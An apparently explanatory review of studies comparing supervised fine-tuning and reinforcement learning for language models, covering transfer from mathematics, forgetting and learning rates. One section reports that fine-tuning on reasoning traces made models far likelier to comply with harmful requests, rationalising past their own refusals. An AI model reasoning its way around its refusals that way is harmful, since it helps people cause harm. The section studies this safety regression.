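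Both studies also used small games with a single correct format and a program to check the answer. Four card ranks can be combined in only 1,820 ways, so the 10,000 hands in Lin and colleagues' training set must contain many repeats, and a model can do well under the training rule partly by remembering solutions. Neither study tested models with more than 11 billion parameters, or open-ended tasks such as writing. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training data for transfer from mathematics to other subjects.

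### Questions about the model's own behaviour

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested models on tasks further from the training task and again found that SFT did worse than RL. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* measures how well models can answer questions about their own behaviour. In one task, the model estimates how likely a given change to a prompt is to change its answer. In others, it predicts its full response, recalls how confident it was, or writes an edit that would change its answer. The researchers ran the model many times to measure what it actually did and compared this with its replies. A skill score of 0 means the model did no better than a simple guess based on its average behaviour, and 1 is the maximum.

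They trained models only on estimating how likely a change to the prompt is to change the answer, then averaged their skill over nine kinds of question:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | +0.108 |
| SFT | −0.069 | −0.019 |
| SFT, then RL | −0.110 | +0.104 |
| RL only | +0.070 | +0.129 |

With both models, SFT lowered the average score below the untrained model's, and RL alone gave the best result. Adding RL after SFT recovered most of the loss in Qwen but none of it in Llama. Zeng and colleagues tried six demonstration formats with Qwen, and all six left it below its untrained score, so the drop was not caused by one poor choice of format.

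Much of Llama's decline came from the form of its replies. On unfamiliar questions it often produced gibberish that the scoring program could not read, and these replies scored zero. Its scores fell most on recalling its confidence and proposing edits, but it got better at predicting its own responses. Zeng and colleagues think that SFT tied the model to the form of the training responses. If so, the problem is similar to the one with compass directions in the navigation task. RL had an advantage here because its reward included a bonus for any reply in the required format.

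The low scores therefore do not show that SFT removed the models' self-knowledge. Llama had almost no measurable skill before SFT, and afterwards its score also fell slightly on the benchmark's version of the question it was trained on. All the SFT examples in this comparison used the same kind of question, and SFT on similarly narrow data failed in the card game. FLAN's results on held-out tasks had improved as its training data covered more kinds of task, but Zeng and colleagues did not report results for SFT on a mixture of their nine kinds of task.

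## Does fine-tuning on mathematics help in other subjects?

Developers would like training on mathematics to help in other subjects, because a program can check answers in mathematics but not in most other fields. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model better at most other tasks, while SFT on the same problems often made it worse at them. Researchers have since got much better results from SFT by training for longer or on more responses.

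### The same problems with SFT and with RL

Huan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer. Qwen3-32B can reply with or without first writing a long chain of thought, called thinking, and the researchers trained one SFT model on each kind of demonstration. For RL, the model wrote 16 solutions each time it was given a problem, and a program rewarded those with the right answer. Training covered the problem set about one and a half times with both methods.

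Four tests covered mathematics, and four covered reasoning in programming, graduate-level science, planning and medicine. Another four needed little reasoning, and included following simple instructions and spotting made-up claims. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Tests | Base model | SFT without thinking | SFT with thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 32.3 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
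| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 29.0 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

For other reasoning, the paper prints 60.0 for RL and 45.2 for SFT without thinking, but the individual scores average 51.0 and 44.1.

To measure transfer, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. For each test *b* in a group *g*, they took the gain as a share of the base model's score, then averaged these relative gains over the group:

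$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b\in g}\left(\frac{s_b}{s_b^{0}}-1\right),\qquad \mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{\Delta_g}{\Delta_{\text{math}}}$$

Here *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of tests in the group, *s*<sub>*b*</sub> is the trained model's score on test *b*, and *s*<sub>*b*</sub><sup>0</sup> is the base model's score on the same test.

A positive index means that the group improved along with mathematics. On the tests that need little reasoning, the index was 29 for RL, −41 for SFT with thinking and −250 for SFT without thinking. The model trained without thinking kept a higher average than the one trained with thinking. Its index was lower because the index is divided by the gain in mathematics, which was small for that model.

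Relative gains also exaggerate progress when the base score is low. For other reasoning, the index calculated from the published scores is about 86 for SFT with thinking and 84 for RL. Nearly all of both values comes from the planning test, where the base model scored only 10.7 and both trained models scored over 65. Without that test, the index is about 15 for RL and roughly zero for SFT. In programming, SFT with thinking lowered the score from 29.7 to 21.9, while RL raised it to 40.6.

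Huan and colleagues also compared nine SFT models with six RL models, most of them from other teams. On the tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models had a negative index, while five of the six RL models had a positive one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT because seven of the SFT models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, so they had more to lose, whereas every RL model started from a base model. In one better-matched pair, both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on the same collection of problems, which covered mathematics as well as subjects such as chemistry and business. The index was −57 for SFT and 39 for RL, so training on several subjects did not by itself prevent the loss.

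### Lost abilities and unreadable answers

Part of the decline in performance may come from the form of the replies. One prompt asked for a resignation email and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. The SFT model began "Okay, so I need to write an email" and then went over the instructions for thousands of tokens without writing the email. The RL model wrote the email, though it also made mistakes, such as leaving out the brackets the user wanted around the title.

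Thinking can change these scores a lot even when the weights stay the same. Huan and colleagues tested Alibaba's finished Qwen3-14B with thinking off and on. Turning it on lowered the model's score from 90.5 to 42.9 on following instructions and from 70.7 to 5.5 on spotting made-up claims. The second test has yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50. A score of 5.5 suggests that the scoring program usually found no answer it could read.

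The SFT model trained with thinking had almost the same scores, 42.3 and 2.3. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence that it had lost the underlying abilities. But the SFT model trained without thinking did about as badly, so long thinking cannot be the only cause of the low scores.

### Eight passes instead of one

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested whether short training was the cause. They fine-tuned the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one solution that Qwen3-32B wrote in thinking mode and a program checked.

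After a single pass over the data, they found limited transfer, as Huan and colleagues had. The competition mathematics score rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but the programming score rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%, and the instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. With one-fifth of the learning rate, the programming score also fell, to 34.4%.

They then trained for eight passes. The table gives averages over three runs.

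| Passes over the data | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions | Tokens per programming response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% | 800 |
| ¼ | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 14,700 |
| ½ | 38.6% | 40.3% | 45.4% | 21,400 |
| 1 | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% | 18,800 |
| 2 | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% | 16,600 |
| 4 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 65.9% | 13,400 |
| 8 | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% | 12,600 |

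Scores dropped sharply within the first quarter of a pass through the training data, then recovered and rose above the base model's. Ren and colleagues call this "dip and recovery". Instruction-following took the longest to recover, and a developer who stopped after one or two passes would have concluded that SFT had damaged it.

Response length helps to explain the dip. After a quarter of a pass, the model had learned to write long reasoning but not yet to bring it to a conclusion. Its responses on the instruction test averaged 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many of them probably ended before the model gave an answer.

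On one geometry problem, after half a pass through the training data, the model derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck and ran out of tokens. After eight passes, it made an arithmetic mistake, checked the result by another method, found the faulty step and corrected it. This is only one example, but it shows a model trained by ordinary SFT recovering from its own error.

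Short training does not fully explain the earlier results. Programming and spotting made-up claims both improved in the one-pass run, with the score for spotting made-up claims rising from 54.7% to 76.0%, but both got worse after one and a half passes in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Their model also went through more weight updates than the one in the one-pass run, so it should have been past the worst of the dip. Differences in the data or the scoring must also have contributed.

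The recovery also occurred when Ren and colleagues trained the model on programming solutions instead of mathematics. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 14.7% to 60.3%. Its programming score fell to 16.2% after half a pass through the training data and ended at 66.9%.

### Seeing the same examples again

Training for eight passes gives the model more weight updates and also uses each example eight times. To separate these effects, Ren and colleagues kept training at 640 updates with batches of 32 examples. They trained one model on 2,500 examples for eight passes and another on 20,000 examples for one pass.

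Repetition worked better than a single pass on nearly every test. The model trained repeatedly on fewer examples scored 51.7% in programming and 59.9% in science, compared with 45.4% and 46.8% for the single-pass model. The single-pass model did slightly better only at spotting made-up claims. Variety still had some value, because eight passes over all 20,000 examples, with larger batches, gave the best results on most tests.

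Sixteen passes over the training data did not lower most test scores if the learning rate gradually fell to zero. When the researchers kept the rate constant, some scores outside mathematics declined late in training. Doubling this constant rate lowered scores on most tests, including mathematics, and responses grew longer again. Response length could therefore be a useful warning sign, since a developer can measure it without a test for every subject.

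### What the solutions contain

The researchers also changed the demonstrations while keeping the training schedule the same. Three of the datasets used the same mathematics problems with different solutions. The first had Qwen3-32B's full solutions, and the second had those solutions with the thinking removed. The third had human-written solutions from the public collection NuminaMath, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps.

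The fourth dataset came from Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game in Chu and colleagues' study. Its demonstrations contain a lot of trial and error but very little mathematical knowledge.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| Full solutions with thinking | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
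| Same solutions without thinking | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with thinking | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The most surprising result is that fine-tuning on Countdown, a number game, improved the model in programming and science. It also helped far more in competition mathematics than training on real mathematics solutions that didn't include the thinking. Ren and colleagues conclude that a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back, can carry over to other subjects. The card-game studies had found a similar effect on a smaller scale, with a written chain of thought helping models handle new rules and harder hands.

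The human-written solutions lowered every score in the table, and longer training recovered little or none of the loss. Conclusions about SFT can therefore depend heavily on the dataset. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop to the solutions' low quality, but the solutions also differed in who wrote them. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the model being trained, so its solutions were probably easier for that model to learn from than human-written ones. The experiment does not separate the effects of quality and authorship.

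The model trained to answer without thinking was slightly better at following instructions than the one trained with thinking, and a reward model scored its answers to open-ended questions higher.

### Smaller models and other families

The same full solutions had very different effects on other base models. Each cell gives the score before and after eight passes.

| Base model | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
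|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5% → 55.1% | 41.8% → 63.3% | 64.2% → 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 48.5% | 54.8% → 56.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.1% → 7.0% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 35.0% → 33.7% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 17.6% → 26.0% | 20.9% → 41.4% | 51.1% → 46.9% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 7.8% → 43.8% | 31.6% → 50.2% | 55.2% → 42.3% |
| Gemma3-27B | 4.7% → 21.5% | 8.2% → 50.3% | 36.2% → 38.5% |

The smallest Qwen model got slightly worse even at mathematics. After eight passes, its programming responses still averaged 28,900 tokens, so it had never left the long-winded stage. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated dozens of times that it should check 17, 53 and 71, until it ran out of tokens. It did improve on some tests, including MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, where its score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%.

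Ren and colleagues compared the small model's predictions with the 14-billion-parameter model's on 11 long training solutions to find what the small model had failed to learn. The large model gave the correct token a higher probability 89% of the time. Its biggest advantages were often on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a conclusion or a change of approach. The small model could follow much of the calculation but was worse at predicting when to stop and reconsider.

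Size only partly explains the difference between models. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B, but it was a weaker base model and barely improved at mathematics after fine-tuning on Countdown. What a model learned in pretraining also seems to affect how much it can gain from the same demonstrations.

The three models in the last rows of the table all improved in programming and science, so that part of the result is not limited to the Qwen family. Some of the improvement may still come from better formatting of answers. The science questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, and a base model that scores 8.2% is probably failing to give a readable answer.

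Instruction following did not recover as well outside the Qwen family. Granite ended 13 points below its starting score and InternLM 4 points below. Qwen3-32B also generated the demonstrations for these models, and none of the models had more than 27 billion parameters.

### Safety fell as reasoning improved

The training that improved models' performance in science and programming also made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5. A response got a 5, which counted as a successful attack, only if it fully did what the user asked.

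SFT on mathematics solutions with thinking raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-14B from 20.0% to 53.7%. SFT on the same problems and final solutions without thinking raised it only to 23.3%, so the thinking caused most of the increase. The demonstrations were about mathematics, so the model was not copying harmful content from them. Qwen3-8B and InternLM2.5-20B also became much less safe after training with thinking.

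The base models often gave a short refusal. After training, a model typically began with a warning, justified helping by saying the request might be educational, and then gave the harmful details. The researchers searched for this kind of reasoning using a list of phrases, and found it in 6.3% of Qwen3-14B's responses before training, 31.0% after SFT without thinking and 67.3% after SFT with thinking.

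During training with thinking, this rate and the attack success rate rose and fell almost together, with a correlation of 0.979, but this does not show that the excuses caused the harmful answers. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as another obstacle. Greater ability could also have contributed, because fuller answers are more likely to receive a 5.

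These results show that a developer cannot assume that training on demonstrations without harmful content leaves safety unchanged. The figures come from base models that had not yet been instruction-tuned, so they do not measure how safe a finished assistant would be.

### Giving SFT as many responses as RL

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. In programming, SFT scored 55.1% and RL scored 44.0%. But their RL run reached only 19.7% on competition mathematics, while Huan and colleagues' RL run reached 55.7% from the same base model. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what RL can do when it works well.

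Hou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics, which they call general reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

SFT usually uses one demonstration per problem, whereas RL in this experiment sampled eight responses per problem, or about 138,000 in total. The researchers therefore ran SFT at both scales. They took the responses from either Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or the model they had trained with RL. At the smaller scale, they kept one correct response per problem where they could find one. The table gives the general-reasoning averages.

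| Source of the responses | One per problem | About 138,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

With one response per problem, the best mix took 70% of its responses from the RL-trained model and scored 40.1, still below RL. With 138,000 responses, SFT on the RL-trained model's text matched RL, and the 90/10 mix scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is too small to show that the mix is better, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4, and the researchers trained each model once and picked the best mix by its test score. When they repeated the large-scale experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mix was half and half and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for RL.

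Although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model, SFT on even 138,000 of its responses scored seven points below RL. The responses that closed the gap came from a model that RL had already trained on the same problems, so this method cannot replace RL. But the result shows that training with the SFT loss can reproduce most of RL's gain if the demonstrations are numerous and close to what the model would write itself. Qwen3-32B's solutions may have had a similar advantage over the human-written ones in Ren and colleagues' experiment, because they may have been closer to what the model would write.

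Hou and colleagues wanted to match everything RL had sampled, so about 71% of the responses in the large datasets had a wrong final answer. SFT on the 39,000 or so correct responses already came close to RL, and adding the wrong ones helped a little more. Two language models checked a sample of the wrong responses and judged the intermediate steps mostly right in 91% and 82% of them. When the researchers replaced about 10,000 wrong responses with new correct ones, the average fell only slightly, from 43.7 to 43.4.

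The larger datasets also required more computation, so Hou and colleagues tried using about the same amount of computation to run SFT for several passes over fewer responses. General reasoning got worse. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that repetition worked better than variety. One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues used long solutions from another model, which were hard to learn in one pass, while text from a trained version of the same model is easy to learn, so a second pass adds little. Neither team tested this. Hou and colleagues' main SFT runs also used a single pass and a low learning rate, the conditions in which Ren and colleagues saw the weakest transfer. Training on Qwen3-14B's responses might have worked better if it had continued for longer.

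### Rare ways of solving a problem

Hou and colleagues think that extra responses help because they contain rare solution methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each response, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction, and found 138, a few very common and many rare. The dataset with one response per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods, and the one with eight covered 132. The responses sampled during RL covered 137. But a method counted as covered if it appeared at least 100 times, so a dataset eight times the size would cover more methods even if nothing else changed.

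A further experiment gives better evidence. The researchers compared a model trained only on responses that used common methods with one trained on the full range. On MMLU-Pro, the first model used rare methods 455 times, 40 of them in correct responses. The second used them 550 times, 108 in correct responses. Training on rare methods therefore made the model use them more often outside mathematics. The comparison does not show how much the rare methods raised the overall score.

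They also proved a result for a very simple one-layer model. Each training question contains *K* clues, and each clue leads to a correct answer by its own method. One method is common in the SFT data and the others are rare. Each test question contains only one of the clues. The SFT model almost always succeeds if that clue's method made up at least 1/log *K* of the training answers, but succeeds at most half the time if the share was 1/*K* or less. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so the model learns all *K* methods and succeeds whichever clue is left.

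The proof assumes that the model starts with no preference for any method. A pretrained model has preferences, and RL can strengthen them, as Kirk and colleagues saw when RLHF made summaries of the same post more alike. The thresholds also depend on a method's share of the data. Sampling eight responses to a problem instead of one makes a rare method more likely to appear, but does not raise that method's expected share. The proof therefore better explains why balanced data would help SFT than why more data helped.

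### Scores below guessing

Some of the scores behind Hou and colleagues' averages are too low to measure reasoning. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would give about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B response per problem, the model scored 1.1%. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program could not find an answer in most responses.

The base model's score was also suspiciously low, at 9.2%. Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 45.0% for the same model, and Ren and colleagues measured 34.8%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Hou and colleagues measured 10.9% and Alibaba measured 70.4%. Hou and colleagues put the questions in a chat template, which may have lowered the scores because the base model had not yet been fine-tuned for chat.

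RL raised the MMLU-Pro score to 45.7%, about the same as Alibaba had reported before any fine-tuning. More than half of RL's total gain on the twelve benchmarks came from MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. Much of the apparent transfer from mathematics may therefore be the model learning to present answers it could already work out.

The same problem affects the comparison between SFT and RL. SFT on one response per problem from the RL-trained model was 5.0 points behind RL on average. Without MMLU-Pro and a variant of it, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points, and SFT on the 70/30 mix then comes within 0.3 points of RL without needing 138,000 responses. The counts of rare methods in correct responses also come from these two tests, so they may partly reflect how many answers the program could read. Hou and colleagues report only averages for the largest SFT runs, so readers cannot tell how much of the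 final improvement came from better reasoning and how much from readable answers.

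## Why does fine-tuning on fixed answers erase more than reinforcement learning does?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it could already do, and in most direct comparisons SFT causes more of this damage than RL. One explanation is that RL trains on responses the model already gives, so it needs to change the model less. Later experiments traced much of the damage to high learning rates.

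### Losing old abilities and failing to gain new ones

Forgetting means losing an ability the model had before fine-tuning. Suppose a model scores 60% on programming, and developers then fine-tune it on chemistry questions. If its programming score drops to 40%, it has forgotten some of its programming. If the score stays at 60% but the model cannot answer chemistry questions slightly different from those it was trained on, its new skill has failed to generalise, which is a separate problem from forgetting.

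Forgetting old skills and failing to generalise new ones are separate problems. A model trained with a learning rate of zero forgets nothing, but it also learns nothing. A model could also learn chemistry well enough to handle any question about it and lose the ability to program. Evidence that RL causes less forgetting therefore does not show that the skills it teaches generalise better to unseen tasks.

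Some tests measure forgetting and failure to generalise together. In Chu and colleagues' navigation task, the starting checkpoint already got most steps right under the changed rule, so the collapse in accuracy after more SFT was partly the loss of an ability the model already had.

### Forgetting at the same level of new skill

A run that learns more usually also forgets more, so comparing one SFT model with one RL model can be misleading. For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore trained dozens of models with different settings. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter Alibaba model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use.

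Both methods used the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept one correct solution per prompt. For RL, they used GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the others. The reward depended only on whether the response was correct, and there was no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting with six other tests, covering abilities such as common sense, programming and following instructions.

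For each method, the researchers plotted the best score on old abilities at each level of accuracy on the new task. The RL curve was nearly flat, while the SFT curve sloped down, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss of old abilities. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some old abilities at first but lost them quickly as accuracy on the new task got high. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started with better scores on the old abilities, but SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off.

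### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, π is the fine-tuned model and τ is the new task. The researchers call π<sub>0</sub> the base model, although the Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned. A developer can calculate this quantity without testing the old abilities.

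Checking the relationship required hundreds of training runs, so the researchers used a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits as even or odd. The network answers with a digit, and any even digit is correct for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, just as many different texts can answer the same question. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

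In the digit task, RL rewarded any digit of the right parity. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another used 0 and 4 for even digits and 1 and 5 for odd ones. The two datasets gave different trade-off curves, but when the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, all the SFT and RL runs fell along a single curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The same kind of curve explained 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights moved explained only 34% to 58% in the digit task.

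The researchers also built an "oracle" dataset for SFT. For each image, they calculated which mix of correct digits was closest to the network's existing predictions, and drew the labels from that mix. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL. So the SFT loss doesn't have to cause more forgetting, and much depends on which correct answers the demonstrations contain. The researchers could calculate the best mix because the task has only ten possible answers, which isn't feasible for tasks like essay writing, where nobody can list every good answer.

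### A worked example

Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.1. It can become fully correct in several ways:

| New behaviour | A | B | Wrong answer | KL from new model to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop only the wrong answer | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Always answer A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.511 |
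| Always answer B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.204 |

With natural logarithms, dropping only the wrong answer costs

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{0.6}+\tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.3}=\ln\frac{1}{0.9}\approx 0.105$$

and always answering B costs ln(1/0.3), or about 1.204. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the cheapest way to become fully correct is to keep the correct answers in their original proportions. Every fully correct model has to pay the 0.105 for giving up the wrong answer. The model that always answers B pays another 1.099, or ln 3, for abandoning the original two-to-one split between A and B.

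RL tends towards solutions that change the model little because it trains on the model's own samples. Suppose A and B are both correct answers that earn the same reward, and the model produces A twice as often as B. Keeping only the correct samples preserves that ratio. SFT moves the model towards whatever the demonstrations contain, so if the teacher always writes B, the model learns to always answer B.

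The researchers also prove that RL reaches the fully correct policy closest to the original model, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. In practice, RL may drift towards the more common answer, as RLHF did in summarisation. Even if the model ended up always answering A, it would move less than half as far from the original model as it would by always answering B.

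The table gives the divergence from the new model to the starting model, while the forgetting law uses the opposite order. In that order, all three values are infinite, because each new model gives zero probability to an answer the starting model sometimes gives. Real models never reach exactly zero, and if each dropped answer keeps a probability of 0.001, the law's divergence is about 0.37 for dropping the wrong answer and 3.94 for always answering B, so the ranking stays the same. In the digit task, the table's order predicted forgetting almost as well as the law's, with an R² of 0.93.

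How much a model forgets may also depend on how close the teacher's answers are to its own. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were probably closer to the teacher's. However, the Gemma model had already been instruction-tuned, so it may also have had more abilities to lose.

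### The model's own responses or its wrong answers

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could explain the gap. It trains on the model's own responses, and it usually makes wrong responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these on the chemistry task by comparing four methods:

| Source of the responses | Learns from right and wrong answers | Learns from right answers only |
|---|---|---|
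| The model being trained | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce gave nearly the same trade-off as GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. The difference in this experiment therefore came from on-policy data, not from learning from wrong answers.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, first released in October 2025, using Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, SFT gained 11.1 points and lost 38.5 on other tests, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not score responses relative to one another, usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when the researchers trained Llama models to follow instructions.

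Both teams disputed an explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Lai's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate ten times higher. SFT also learned more on one task, reaching 62.2% on questions about pathology images compared with 41.3% for GRPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

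Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai's explanation as learning from wrong answers. The June 2026 version of Lai's paper puts it differently and credits selective updates. GRPO weights each response by

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the response's reward, and r̄ and σ<sub>r</sub> are the mean and standard deviation for that prompt. If every response gets the same reward, GRPO makes no update. Questions the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, therefore leave it unchanged, whereas SFT pushes it towards the demonstration in both cases.

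Other experiments suggest that this does not fully explain the gap. 1–0 Reinforce still updates the model when every response is right, yet models trained with it forgot little. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on correct responses written by the starting model. This excluded every question the model had failed in all five attempts, so SFT no longer trained it on answers far from any it could produce. Even so, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tests after training on general knowledge.

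That result is also a problem for Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation. They proved that correct responses sampled from the starting model are the closest possible target to that model, so training on them should do little damage. The model may have forgotten because it memorised the few responses it saw for each prompt, or because the learning rate was too high. Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less. They got better results by regularly replacing the training data with new responses from the model.

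KL divergence was a weaker predictor in their experiments too. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports an RL model that kept more of its old abilities than an SFT model, although its KL divergence was larger.

### Why the usual picture predicts the opposite

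Researchers often call SFT "mode-covering" and RL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak in a distribution, such as one typical way of answering. SFT minimises the forward KL, which favours covering every peak in the data. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, which compares the same two distributions in the opposite order and lets the model settle on one peak. This suggests that SFT should keep old abilities and RL should lose them.

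Chen and colleagues studied the puzzle with a simulation in which the model produces single numbers instead of text. An old peak near −3 stands for existing abilities, and a new peak near 3.5 for the new task. When the model could have only one peak, forward KL caused less forgetting than reverse KL, as usually expected. By the time the model had learned the new task, its overlap with the old peak, on a scale from 0 to 1, had fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and by 0.70 with reverse KL.

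Chen and colleagues then gave the model two peaks, one close to the old target and a spare one elsewhere. Reverse KL moved the spare peak to the new target and left the old one almost unchanged. Forward KL stretched the spare peak and also took probability from the old one, whose overlap fell by 0.12. They argue that a pretrained language model is more like this two-peaked model, because it already has many ways of responding.

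SFT covers only what is in its data, and fine-tuning data often contains only the new task, which is why the usual picture is wrong. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves, for a similar two-peak model, that if all the SFT data comes from the new peak, the loss is lowest when the old peak has zero probability. If some old data is mixed in, the best model gives the old peak a probability equal to the old data's share of the mix. The RL target in this analysis explicitly includes the old behaviour, so RL's advantage there comes partly from a more complete target, not only from the order of the KL.

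A simulation with one distribution omits the fact that a language model has a separate distribution for each prompt. Making a new chemistry answer more likely therefore doesn't directly make code less likely in response to a programming prompt. Any damage to coding ability has to come from changes to the weights that both tasks share.

RL can also cause forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, it began to lose the old peak when the new target was far from the spare peak. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting the model's changes on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data is close enough to the old. Divergence on a new task is probably also a less reliable predictor of forgetting on other tasks when the new data is far from the old.

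### A smaller learning rate

In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues showed how much the learning rate matters. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked reasoning. The general tests covered programming, school mathematics and following instructions. The table gives averages over the three models.

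| Learning rate | Medical calculations | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 53.4% | 69.2% |
| 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 55.8% | 38.1% |

The higher learning rate raised the score on the new medical task by 2.4 points but lowered the score on the general tests by 31.1 points. A developer who looked only at the medical score would have chosen the higher rate. According to Jiacheng Lin and colleagues, many earlier reports of severe forgetting came from experiments with learning rates at least this high.

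They also derived an upper limit on the damage. If fine-tuning improves the model's predictions on the new task by Δ, its predictions on old material get worse by at most

$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where λ is the size of each step, and *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so some forgetting may remain however small the steps are. The two constants depend mainly on tokens the model finds unlikely, which receive the largest gradients. This fits another of the team's results, in which a model trained to output only a product label, without reasoning, tolerated a higher learning rate. The formula limits the possible damage, so it does not prove that large steps always cause more.

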